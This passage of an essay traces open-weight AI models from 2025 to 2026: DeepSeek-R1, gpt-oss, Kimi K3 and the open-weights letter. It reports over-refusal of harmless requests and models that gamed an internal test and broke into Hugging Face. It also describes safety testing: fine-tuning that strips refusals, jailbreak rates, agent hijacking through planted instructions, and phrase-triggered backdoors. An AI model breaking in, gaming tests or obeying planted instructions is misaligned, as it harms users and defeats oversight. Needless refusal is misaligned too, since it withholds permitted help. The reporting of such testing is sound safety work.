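The open-source movement plausibly contributed to the decline of the forbidden-use lists. It had opposed limits on use for decades, its new definition explicitly excluded them, and DeepSeek dropped its list less than three months after the definition was published. But the definition excludes commercial limits just as firmly, and those have become more common. It also requires detailed information about training data, which the leading developers still withhold. If they had changed their licences to meet the definition, they would be unlikely to have ignored its other requirements.

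In some cases developers changed the label instead. Moonshot called K2's licence "modified MIT" but dropped that name for K3, which it consistently describes as "open weight". Willison gives the company credit for this. Critics of openwashing can count the change as a success because the description is now accurate, although the licence terms became stricter.

Competition for developers fits the record better. In April 2025 Willison wrote that Llama's licence was becoming "much more of a liability", because people now had good alternatives and the terms were just limiting enough to make them choose those instead. A programmer choosing between two similar models will tend to take the one whose licence their company's lawyers approved years ago. Companies that release models therefore have a reason to drop any term that ordinary customers have to read, including a list of forbidden uses. A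 clause that affects only cloud platforms drives away few of those customers and may bring in a good deal of money.

Commercial limits are also easier to enforce than bans on uses such as harassment. Few companies host models, and those that do advertise what they sell and have reputations to lose. When K3 came out, Willison found seven providers already offering it, most at the same price as Moonshot. This suggests that the licence left them little room to undercut Moonshot, though it doesn't prove that Moonshot set their prices. Someone who uses a model on a laptop to harass people doesn't advertise it, so a developer can do little to enforce a clause against harassment.

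The two explanations overlap somewhat, because companies trust Apache and MIT partly thanks to decades of work by the open-source movement. Developers also kept using licences that list forbidden uses, although the number of permissive licences grew much faster. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues found use-restricted licences on 12.1% of licensed models, half the share of early 2024, even though they now counted more kinds of licence. The number of models with these licences still rose from about 45,000 to about 78,000, because the total number of licensed models had grown so much.

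Dropping the bans probably reduced safety only slightly, because they had mainly restrained people who were inclined to obey them. A start-up can now sell an erotic chatbot built on Gemma without breaking Google's licence, but the change makes almost no difference to someone who wants to defraud pensioners.

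## DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek and the American company OpenAI each released a strong open-weight model under a permissive licence, DeepSeek-R1 in January and gpt-oss in August. With so few restrictions on use, more depends on what the developer does before release. DeepSeek published no safety tests with its model, while OpenAI retrained its own as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI also talked much more about democracy, so the two releases give little support to the idea that such language makes developers careless.

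### What came with R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model*, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training it on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarding it for getting them right. Training an early version this way, without any worked examples, raised its score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, slightly ahead of o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model.

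DeepSeek released R1 online together with its early version and six smaller models trained on R1's output. R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many to run on almost any home computer, but the smallest of the six has only 1.5 billion. Guo and colleagues wrote that they were publishing the models "to support the research community", which could use R1 to train better small models. This modest aim was unrelated to taking power from large companies.

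The January paper had one paragraph on preventing harm. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek checked R1's whole response, including its reasoning, for harmful content. But the paper gave no safety test results, so a company that wanted to build on R1 couldn't tell how often it would help with a crime. The only measured effect of the safety training was a lower score on a test of short factual questions in Chinese. R1 got 63.7%, while DeepSeek's earlier model V3 got 68.0%, because R1 now refused to answer some of the questions. Few questions on such a test are about dangerous subjects, so these refusals probably had more to do with Chinese politics.

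In February the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 it had retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. The release is a strong example of what Eric Hartford had argued two years earlier, that people shouldn't be stuck with the values of whichever company trained a model.

### Why Liang gave it away

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for it, explained his reasons for openness in a Chinese interview in July 2024. He thought any advantage from keeping a model closed would be "short-lived" because others would catch up with OpenAI anyway, according to the translation quoted in the University of Technology Sydney article *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* In his view, the lasting advantage was a team that had learned by doing the work, which DeepSeek would keep even if it published its papers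 and code. He added that engineers enjoy having others follow them, and called openness "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one".

This resembles the leaked Google memo's claim that nobody had a moat, but Liang was acting on it and could afford to. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the interview, High-Flyer had last been worth $8 billion, and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money from anyone else. DeepSeek had committed to open-sourcing all its models, and it sold access to them so cheaply that it set off a price war in China. Like Meta that year, it didn't depend on income from selling access.

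DeepSeek also had business reasons for releasing its models openly. A Reuters profile carried in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes a company that hoped others would build consumer and business products on its models, which is easier if the models are widely available. By 2026 DeepSeek had outside investors, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* reports that in May of that year Liang explained to them why open models can help businesses. Culture may still have been his main reason for openness, but investors usually want to hear a commercial reason too.

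### How R1 became a story about Silicon Valley

R1 roughly matched a leading American model, cost much less to use, and came from a company few Americans had heard of. Share prices fell sharply a week after the release. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* put the damage to technology companies at $1 trillion, and contrasted OpenAI, which was "maximizing profits" behind closed doors, with DeepSeek and Meta, whose models experts could examine. MR Online, a socialist website, introduced its translation of Liang's interview as the story of an "Eastern-led revolution" that challenged Silicon Valley's claim to AI's future. In the interview, Liang responds to questions about the price war among Chinese companies by saying of DeepSeek, "We never intended to be a disruptor".

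Commentators supplied the political language that DeepSeek had left out of its paper. Some of it was fair, because any hosting company could now sell access to a model about as good as o1, which made it harder for OpenAI to charge high prices.

But R1 depended more on American companies than the story suggested. DeepSeek trained it on 512 Nvidia chips, and two of the six small models started from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in a later version of the paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they didn't deliberately add any.

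DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, a very low figure for a model of this quality. That covers only the work done on top of V3, which had cost far more. A start-up with $294,000 could try something similar only if it already had a model like V3, which DeepSeek had made freely available.

### Altman's remark and the two delays

On 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about publishing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and said, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here" (Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority.

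Headlines about Altman's remark mostly kept the phrase "the wrong side of history". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) tied the remark to the "DeepSeek shock", and the timing makes that link convincing. OpenAI had published no open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and people had complained about its name for years. Altman's phrase sounds like a moral admission, but concern about losing customers could also explain it.

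In March Altman promised an open model, according to VentureBeat (2025). In June he postponed the release to later in the summer, saying OpenAI's researchers had made an unexpected advance and needed more time. In July, days before the new date, he postponed it again, saying OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

Waiting was still unusual for a company under competitive pressure. Chinese developers released two strong open models that month while OpenAI waited, and those releases also affected OpenAI's safety case.

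### American values

On 23 July, while OpenAI was still testing, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The passage on open models, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives several practical reasons to encourage them. Start-ups can use open models without depending on a supplier. Businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send to another company. Academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments. These reasons would also have fit in Mozilla's 2023 letter.

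The plan also says America needs "leading open models founded on American values" because open models could become world standards in business and research. This would give them "geostrategic" value, a term FedScoop (2025) quotes from the plan. The new administration thus chose to promote open models, which the NTIA had considered a year earlier before settling for monitoring them. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from technology that Americans shared.

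Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains that the plan was meant to win back countries worried about their sovereignty. Qwen and DeepSeek models already supported a great deal of research and industry around the world, and a free model that these countries can run and inspect is more attractive to them than a contract with an American supplier.

The strategy is odd, though, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model once a ministry has downloaded it. A ministry that downloads an American model therefore becomes almost as independent of Washington as one that downloads a Chinese model becomes of Beijing. The United States gains influence only through what the developer trained into the model and through the ministry's habit of downloading the next one.

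### Two meanings of "democratic"

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August. The larger version has 117 billion parameters and runs on one data-centre processor. The smaller one has 21 billion and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that broad access to these American models "helps expand democratic AI rails", by which the company meant infrastructure for others to build on.

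A second post that day, OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), used the language of democracy in two different senses. It described the release as "democratizing access to AI", so that the technology would be "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few", which is the familiar claim about use and development. OpenAI also hoped that "swing states" would build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI", where "democratic" refers to the government of the country the model comes from.

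That second sense isn't among the four that Seger and colleagues identified, and it has nothing to do with how many people can use a model. In this sense, a closed model from California is democratic and R1 isn't, even though anyone may download and change R1 on terms at least as generous as those of gpt-oss. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already done much to put AI in the hands of the many, so OpenAI's post makes more sense as an argument about which country's models they should use. OpenAI itself makes this argument when it calls AI models "a form of soft power".

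National policy explains this wording better than it explains the release. OpenAI wrote that it had designed the models to align with American policy priorities, and cited the Action Plan. But Altman had promised an open model four months before the plan came out. OpenAI had also argued in a March submission to the White House that both open and closed models would help people build on "American rails", so the company and the government probably influenced each other.

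OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself. The larger gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, and two days later OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-5 without publishing its weights. OpenAI told developers in the gpt-oss announcement that its paid service was still the best option if they wanted images or built-in tools. A free model can bring in developers who would otherwise have started with Qwen, and some of them will later want to pay for something better.

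### Playing the attacker

Developers had usually tested an open model's safety by making harmful requests and counting the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify first. The OpenAI team therefore attacked gpt-oss themselves before its release.

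OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, where misuse could do the most damage. OpenAI didn't release these versions.

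Retraining easily removed almost all of the model's refusals and preserved its general abilities. OpenAI therefore knew that its safety tuning wouldn't stop an attacker who retrained the model, so its case for release had to rest on what the attacker could do with the result.

Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model reaches the "High" risk level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a basis for comparison.

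- In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than R1's May update.
- In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Five exercises simulated an attack on a computer network, and no model completed any of them unaided.

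OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the High level even after this training. OpenAI released the model for that reason and because it added little to what people could already download, an argument from marginal risk.

The marginal argument became easier for OpenAI to make as other companies released new open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Alibaba then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison, and they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had kept to its original schedule, the same model would have been a larger step beyond the models already public.

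Wallace and colleagues warned that the small steps between open releases could add up to a high risk, and said developers should therefore consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's fixed threshold limits absolute risk, unlike the NTIA's conditions, but it binds only OpenAI. If a competitor publishes a model above the threshold, OpenAI's restraint won't stop anyone from using that ability.

OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous for the comparison, but tested the Chinese models roughly as released, using tricks to get around their refusals. The Chinese models could probably be made more dangerous than their scores showed, which would mean gpt-oss added even less danger beyond what was already available.

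Three outside parties reviewed the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluator METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It rejected a request to use a stronger set-up for AI agents in every test because it expected little gain. That may have been right, but OpenAI wanted to release the model and also decided when the testing was good enough. The reviewers could advise OpenAI but not stop it from releasing the model.

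A more basic limit is that the test used 2025 methods, and someone with better training methods in 2028 can apply them to the same weights. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small and that the model might have performed better with more elaborate software around it. Their result is good evidence about the first year or two after release, but weaker evidence about later years.

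OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, partly to see what people would do with each version. For gpt-oss in 2025, it simulated misuse privately, then published both versions on the same day. Private testing is probably better at finding rare and serious dangers, since the nine months without a reported attack during GPT-2's release may only mean that nobody competent tried. But it finds only the dangers that testers think to look for. OpenAI partly addressed this limitation with a $500,000 contest to find new safety problems, held after the weights were public.

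The threshold also gives OpenAI a principled reason never to publish its best models. In July 2025, the company had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High risk in biology. OpenAI can put safeguards around such a model on its own service, but not around published weights. Keeping its best models closed therefore fits both its safety policy and its business plan, and it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone which was the reason.

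### Too many refusals, and too few

People who ran gpt-oss at home soon complained that it refused harmless requests. On Reddit's forum for local models, users posted examples of its visible reasoning, in which it kept checking whether OpenAI's policy allowed an answer. Users had made the same complaint about Llama 2 two years earlier. OpenAI's own results don't show how common the problem was with gpt-oss, because OpenAI scored the model on whether its output was unsafe, and a model that refused every request would have received a perfect score.

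gpt-oss didn't refuse everything it was supposed to. On a standard set of harmful requests, the larger version responded safely at least 96.7% of the time in every category. In longer, more realistic conversations, it did so only 69.2% of the time when users wanted help with non-violent crime and 81.7% for violent crime. These rates were similar to o4-mini's. The complaints that it refused too much could still be accurate. Safety tuning can easily make a model refuse requests that contain alarming words without making it good at recognizing harmful intent over a longer conversation.

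As with Llama 2, hobbyists soon published versions without the refusals, so the refusals mostly annoyed people who used the unmodified model.

### DeepSeek's safety report

In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper that added a safety report. According to *Nature*'s news staff, the team added details about safety in response to reviewers' comments. Neither DeepSeek's licence nor the people downloading the model had required these details.

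For the main test, Guo and colleagues wrote 20 sensitive questions in each of 28 categories and asked them in Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120 questions. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a bare refusal.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Bare refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
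| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |

DeepSeek runs its filter on its own service. The filter checks the user's message for certain keywords and, if it finds any, uses V3 to decide whether to withdraw the answer. The paper prints V3's instructions in full. They cover weapons, fraud and suicide, and they also require answers to follow "relevant local policies" and not to "glorify counter-mainstream culture". The rule about culture is broad and could apply to many works of literature.

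Anyone who downloads R1 without adding a filter gets the model in the table's first row, which gives unsafe answers a quarter of the time. Guo and colleagues recommend adding a filter. They call R1's own safety "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is a fair reading of these figures.

The table also shows that OpenAI's o1 refused half of the sensitive questions outright. Claude refused very few and was nearly as safe, because it tended to give a relevant answer with a warning. The figures don't measure how often a model refuses harmless questions, but they suggest that a developer can make a model reasonably safe without making it refuse often.

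The report covers the filter, public safety tests, DeepSeek's own questions, other languages, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues write that further training could undo a public model's safety protections, but unlike OpenAI, they didn't test what their own model, R1, could do after such training.

The difference in language doesn't explain why the two companies did such different amounts of safety work. OpenAI already had a risk framework and a testing team for its closed products, and American politicians had been asking about open models since the LLaMA leak. DeepSeek was a much smaller company trying to catch up. Chinese rules on generative AI apply mainly to services offered to the public, which may be why DeepSeek put more effort into its filter than into the weights.

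### The American government's tests

The Action Plan had directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published its results on DeepSeek on 30 September, and NIST summarized them in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The center ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4).

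| Subject | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, R1's May update answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Hijacking | Agents built on R1's May update were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
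| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives |

CAISI was not a neutral judge. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. NIST gives only a ratio for hijacking, and a rate 12 times higher is much less worrying if the baseline is 0.5% than if it is 5%. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by national bias. It is also compatible with DeepSeek's own figures, since a model can refuse many plain requests and still comply with disguised ones.

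The jailbreak result matters less for open weights because a skilled attacker who has the weights can retrain the model instead, which works better than a jailbreak and also works on gpt-oss. The 8% mostly reflects protection against people who lack the skill or won't make the effort to retrain the model, or who can reach it only through someone else's application. There are many such people, so the protection is worth having.

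Hijacking is more serious because it harms honest users. Suppose an agent based on R1 reads a company's email and one message contains hidden instructions to send out passwords. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent out login details and ran malicious software. Nobody can defend this weakness as freedom from a developer's values, since the computer's owner doesn't want it either. OpenAI's open models were also partly vulnerable to unwanted instructions. In one of the company's tests, the larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for the closed o4-mini.

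The propaganda result is the closest anyone came to measuring the values discussed in the Action Plan. It supports the view that a model's country of origin matters even when its weights are public, at least for people who don't retrain it.

DeepSeek's models kept improving, and NIST later called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4 scored 90% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 32% on a difficult hacking test, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

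CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. For most of that time, DeepSeek had published no safety report for R1, but this evidently deterred few people.

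## The 2026 letter on open weights and the threat of a ban

In July 2026, a year and a half after DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese company released a model that came close to the best American ones. This time some American officials wanted to ban companies in the United States from using it. Much of the American AI industry responded by signing a public letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, eventually signed it too.

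### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July under the slogan "Open Frontier Intelligence". The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Moonshot AI admitted that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported that it consistently beat the other models in the comparison. The company recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips, so very few people will run it at home.

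Moonshot first offered K3 only through its own services, then released the weights on 27 July. It gave no safety reason for the delay, though this looks like a staged release, and spent the time working with hosting companies and volunteer developers to get the software running. In the launch post, Moonshot warned that K3 may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" and advised developers to write stricter instructions if that worried them. The post included no safety test results.

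Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability through the hosted version and published their findings four days before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and step 28.5 for the best American models.

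K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safety tuning didn't prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. K3 was a clear advance for open models at hacking, but it came nowhere near giving everyone the abilities of the best closed models.

### The reports of a ban

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived interest in restricting Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

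- putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence;
- an official warning about Chinese laboratories, which would have discouraged companies from using their models;
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

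Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all four, even though the administration was officially promoting American open models at the time. Some of those colleagues had since left. In June 2026 an interagency panel had gone further and approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

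The day after the Axios report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that officials had found the watermarks of American models in Chinese ones, and that the United States could impose sanctions for theft. Huxiu's Chinese analysis, *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026; roughly, "the open letter that never mentions Chinese AI"), reports that he also raised a third option besides sanctions and the Entity List, requiring American companies to tell their customers when they use a Chinese model. Huxiu thinks this might hurt a start-up more than a ban would, because nervous customers would press it to stop using the model.

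### From 25 signatures to more than 270

Microsoft organized the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which came out on 24 July. Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted it in his first post on X. The first 25 signatories also included Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) said that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. That is not quite right, since Microsoft had long sold OpenAI's models through its cloud and Meta's newest model, Muse Spark, was closed at the time.

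Huxiu predicted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not possibly sign the letter. The letter advises companies to save the most capable models for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones for everything else, which Huxiu read as advice to pay those three less. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that OpenAI and Google signed that same weekend.

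Huxiu may have been wrong partly because signing the letter committed the signatories to nothing. They ask the government for several things but don't promise to publish any model, to test one before publishing it, or to use a particular licence. OpenAI could therefore sign and still keep its best models closed. It also had a reason, unrelated to open weights, to oppose a ban. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI disliked the idea of officials deciding which models companies may offer. A few weeks earlier, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns.

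*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories to the letter by 2 August, and *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reported more than 270 a day later. The total overstates the number of independent opinions. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed, as did a lobbying group they had founded together. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub also signed separately.

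Most signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and six weeks after the letter it agreed to buy Hugging Face. Replit builds its service on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that it hoped Chinese competition would "apply some price pressure". DoorDash, another signatory, sends some internal tasks to Kimi. SpaceX, which also signed, had bought the maker of Cursor, whose coding model is built on Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). These interests explain fairly well why so many companies signed, but they aren't evidence for or against the letter's arguments.

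### Democratization without the word

The letter does not use the word "democratize", but its main claims are familiar. According to the letter, open weights expand access, because a start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without training one. They increase competition, which keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also give customers more control over their data and protect them from dependence on one supplier.

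In Seger and colleagues' terms, these claims are about use, development and profits. The letter does not address governance, since the control it promises goes to the organization that runs the model, as in Mistral's founding statement. The letter is more accurate than much of what companies had written since 2022 because it leaves out the word "democratize". Seger and colleagues had recommended "broad accessibility" instead, and the signatories come close when they call open models "more accessible, adaptable, and widely available".

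The letter adds a national argument to the older claims. The signatories write that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. They use "sovereignty" to describe the independence of engineers and entrepreneurs as well as the country's, which makes a business decision about suppliers sound more important.

The arguments from access and from leadership support different policies, because the most capable open models in July 2026 were Chinese. An American start-up that uses K3 gets lower prices and a model it can adapt, as the letter promises. But its choice does nothing for American leadership in making models, and may weaken it by taking a customer away from an American developer. Somebody who cared mainly about leadership could accept most of the letter and still support banning K3 and subsidizing American alternatives. The signatories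 avoid this difficulty by never mentioning China. Huang was more direct, and told Axios two days before the letter that American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models.

The signatories ask for cheaper computing for start-ups and researchers, public datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. The computing they request resembles the public cluster that California's SB 1047 would have created, and it would help outsiders train their own models more than published weights would. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", as did those who argued from marginal risk in 2023 and 2024.

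### Weights and source code

The letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now runs most of the internet. Its signatories argue that openness made software more secure than secrecy did, and that the same may be true of AI.

The comparison depends on people being able to read what has been published. Source code sets out what a computer will do, so a programmer who suspects that a login page is leaking passwords can find the lines responsible, delete them and show other people the change. K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, and no single number corresponds to an instruction such as "leak the password". Huxiu argues that the signatories use the language of transparency to make a different argument, that a model is safer when more people can test it.

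That is still a good argument. Besides testing the model in private, people who have the weights can retrain it to find out how dangerous it might become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They can also study its internal calculations, which researchers can partly interpret. A closed model's paying customers can do much less of this.

But a test can only reveal behaviour that it triggers. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a request contains one particular phrase, chosen from a million possible phrases. A team that tries 10,000 of them has a 1% chance of finding the right one. Public source code can hide things too. In 2024 somebody planted a back door in xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, and an engineer discovered it only because logins had become slightly slow. But he could then trace the cause through the files. Somebody who noticed K3 behaving oddly would find it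 much harder to work out why.

Open weights also differ from software in how they can be repaired. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The signatories most needed the comparison with software to support their argument about safety, but it works better as an argument about economics, because a free component, whether an operating system or a language model, lets thousands of companies build things they couldn't otherwise afford.

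### The quarrel over distillation

Willison was surprised that the letter defended *distillation*. In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way in 2023. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique in a long tradition of building on existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and want narrow rules against them.

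Anthropic's complaint was about something much bigger than Alpaca. In a June letter to members of Congress, which Huxiu describes, it accused people linked to a Chinese team of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28 million exchanges with Claude. *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that White House officials said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already promised in April to act against foreign companies that exploited American models.

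Huxiu criticizes the signatories for defining distillation so broadly that the definition also covers this much narrower dispute about fraud. A shop that pays for 10,000 answers to train a customer-service model and an operation with 25,000 fake accounts are both "using one model's outputs to help train or improve another". Most people would probably treat the two differently. The letter allows for that with the word "unlawful", but it doesn't explain whether distillation becomes unlawful because of the false names, the scale, the breach of a company's terms or the competing product. American developers need to know, since many of them distil models too.

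Anthropic was in an awkward position to make the accusation. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that critics pointed to the $1.5 billion the company had paid to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but opening accounts under false names would still be fraud.

Distillation also complicates the hope that open models will keep closed companies in check. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress relied on abilities extracted from American models. If they are right, the best open models depend on someone continuing to pay for expensive closed ones. Cheap copies can lower prices for a while, but if prices fall too far, closed companies may produce less to copy.

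### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that didn't sign the letter. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had written that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". The source's claim and Amodei's could both be true, because the source didn't name Anthropic.

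Amodei described two fears and argued that a ban would help with neither. He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build better models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. Whether it published the weights would make no difference, and the most dangerous model might be one that it gave only to its army. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for hacking or biological attacks. He thought open weights carried more risk here, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But a ban would bind American businesses, and "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei acknowledged that his own company would have profited from a ban.

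He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Models from universities and start-ups would mostly be exempt. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) similarly proposed letting models into the American market only if they passed such tests.

A rule like this applies equally to open and closed models on paper, but it would affect them differently. If a model can give real help with a dangerous virus, a closed developer might pass by adding a filter and watching for suspicious customers. An open developer can't rely on either, so it would have to remove the ability from the weights or not publish them. For the most capable models, compulsory testing could therefore work much like a ban. That may be the right result if the danger is real, but it helps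 explain why people who build on open models were suspicious of a company that said it opposed bans.

The rule would also be hard to apply to Moonshot. The United States can keep K3 out of the American market, but that again affects mainly law-abiding businesses, while a criminal can download the weights elsewhere. Amodei recognized that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. He thought this possible for biological weapons, since China doesn't want a pandemic either. Without such an agreement, the rule would mostly restrain American open models.

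Amodei agreed with the letter on access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was a virus that an attacker could make quickly from widely available materials, while a vaccine would take years to make and distribute. The signatories had argued from computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses first, and each side may be right about its own example.

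Events that summer and autumn gave each side evidence. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal test. This supported the signatories' warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It also supported those who wanted tighter control, because a company can at least shut down a model on its own servers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) counts the break-in and K3 among the shocks that turned a debate among executives into an urgent policy question. According to the House committees, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches support Amodei's side, but they can't show whether open models help attackers more than defenders, since prevented attacks rarely make the news.

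### Corporate power and the dissident's laptop

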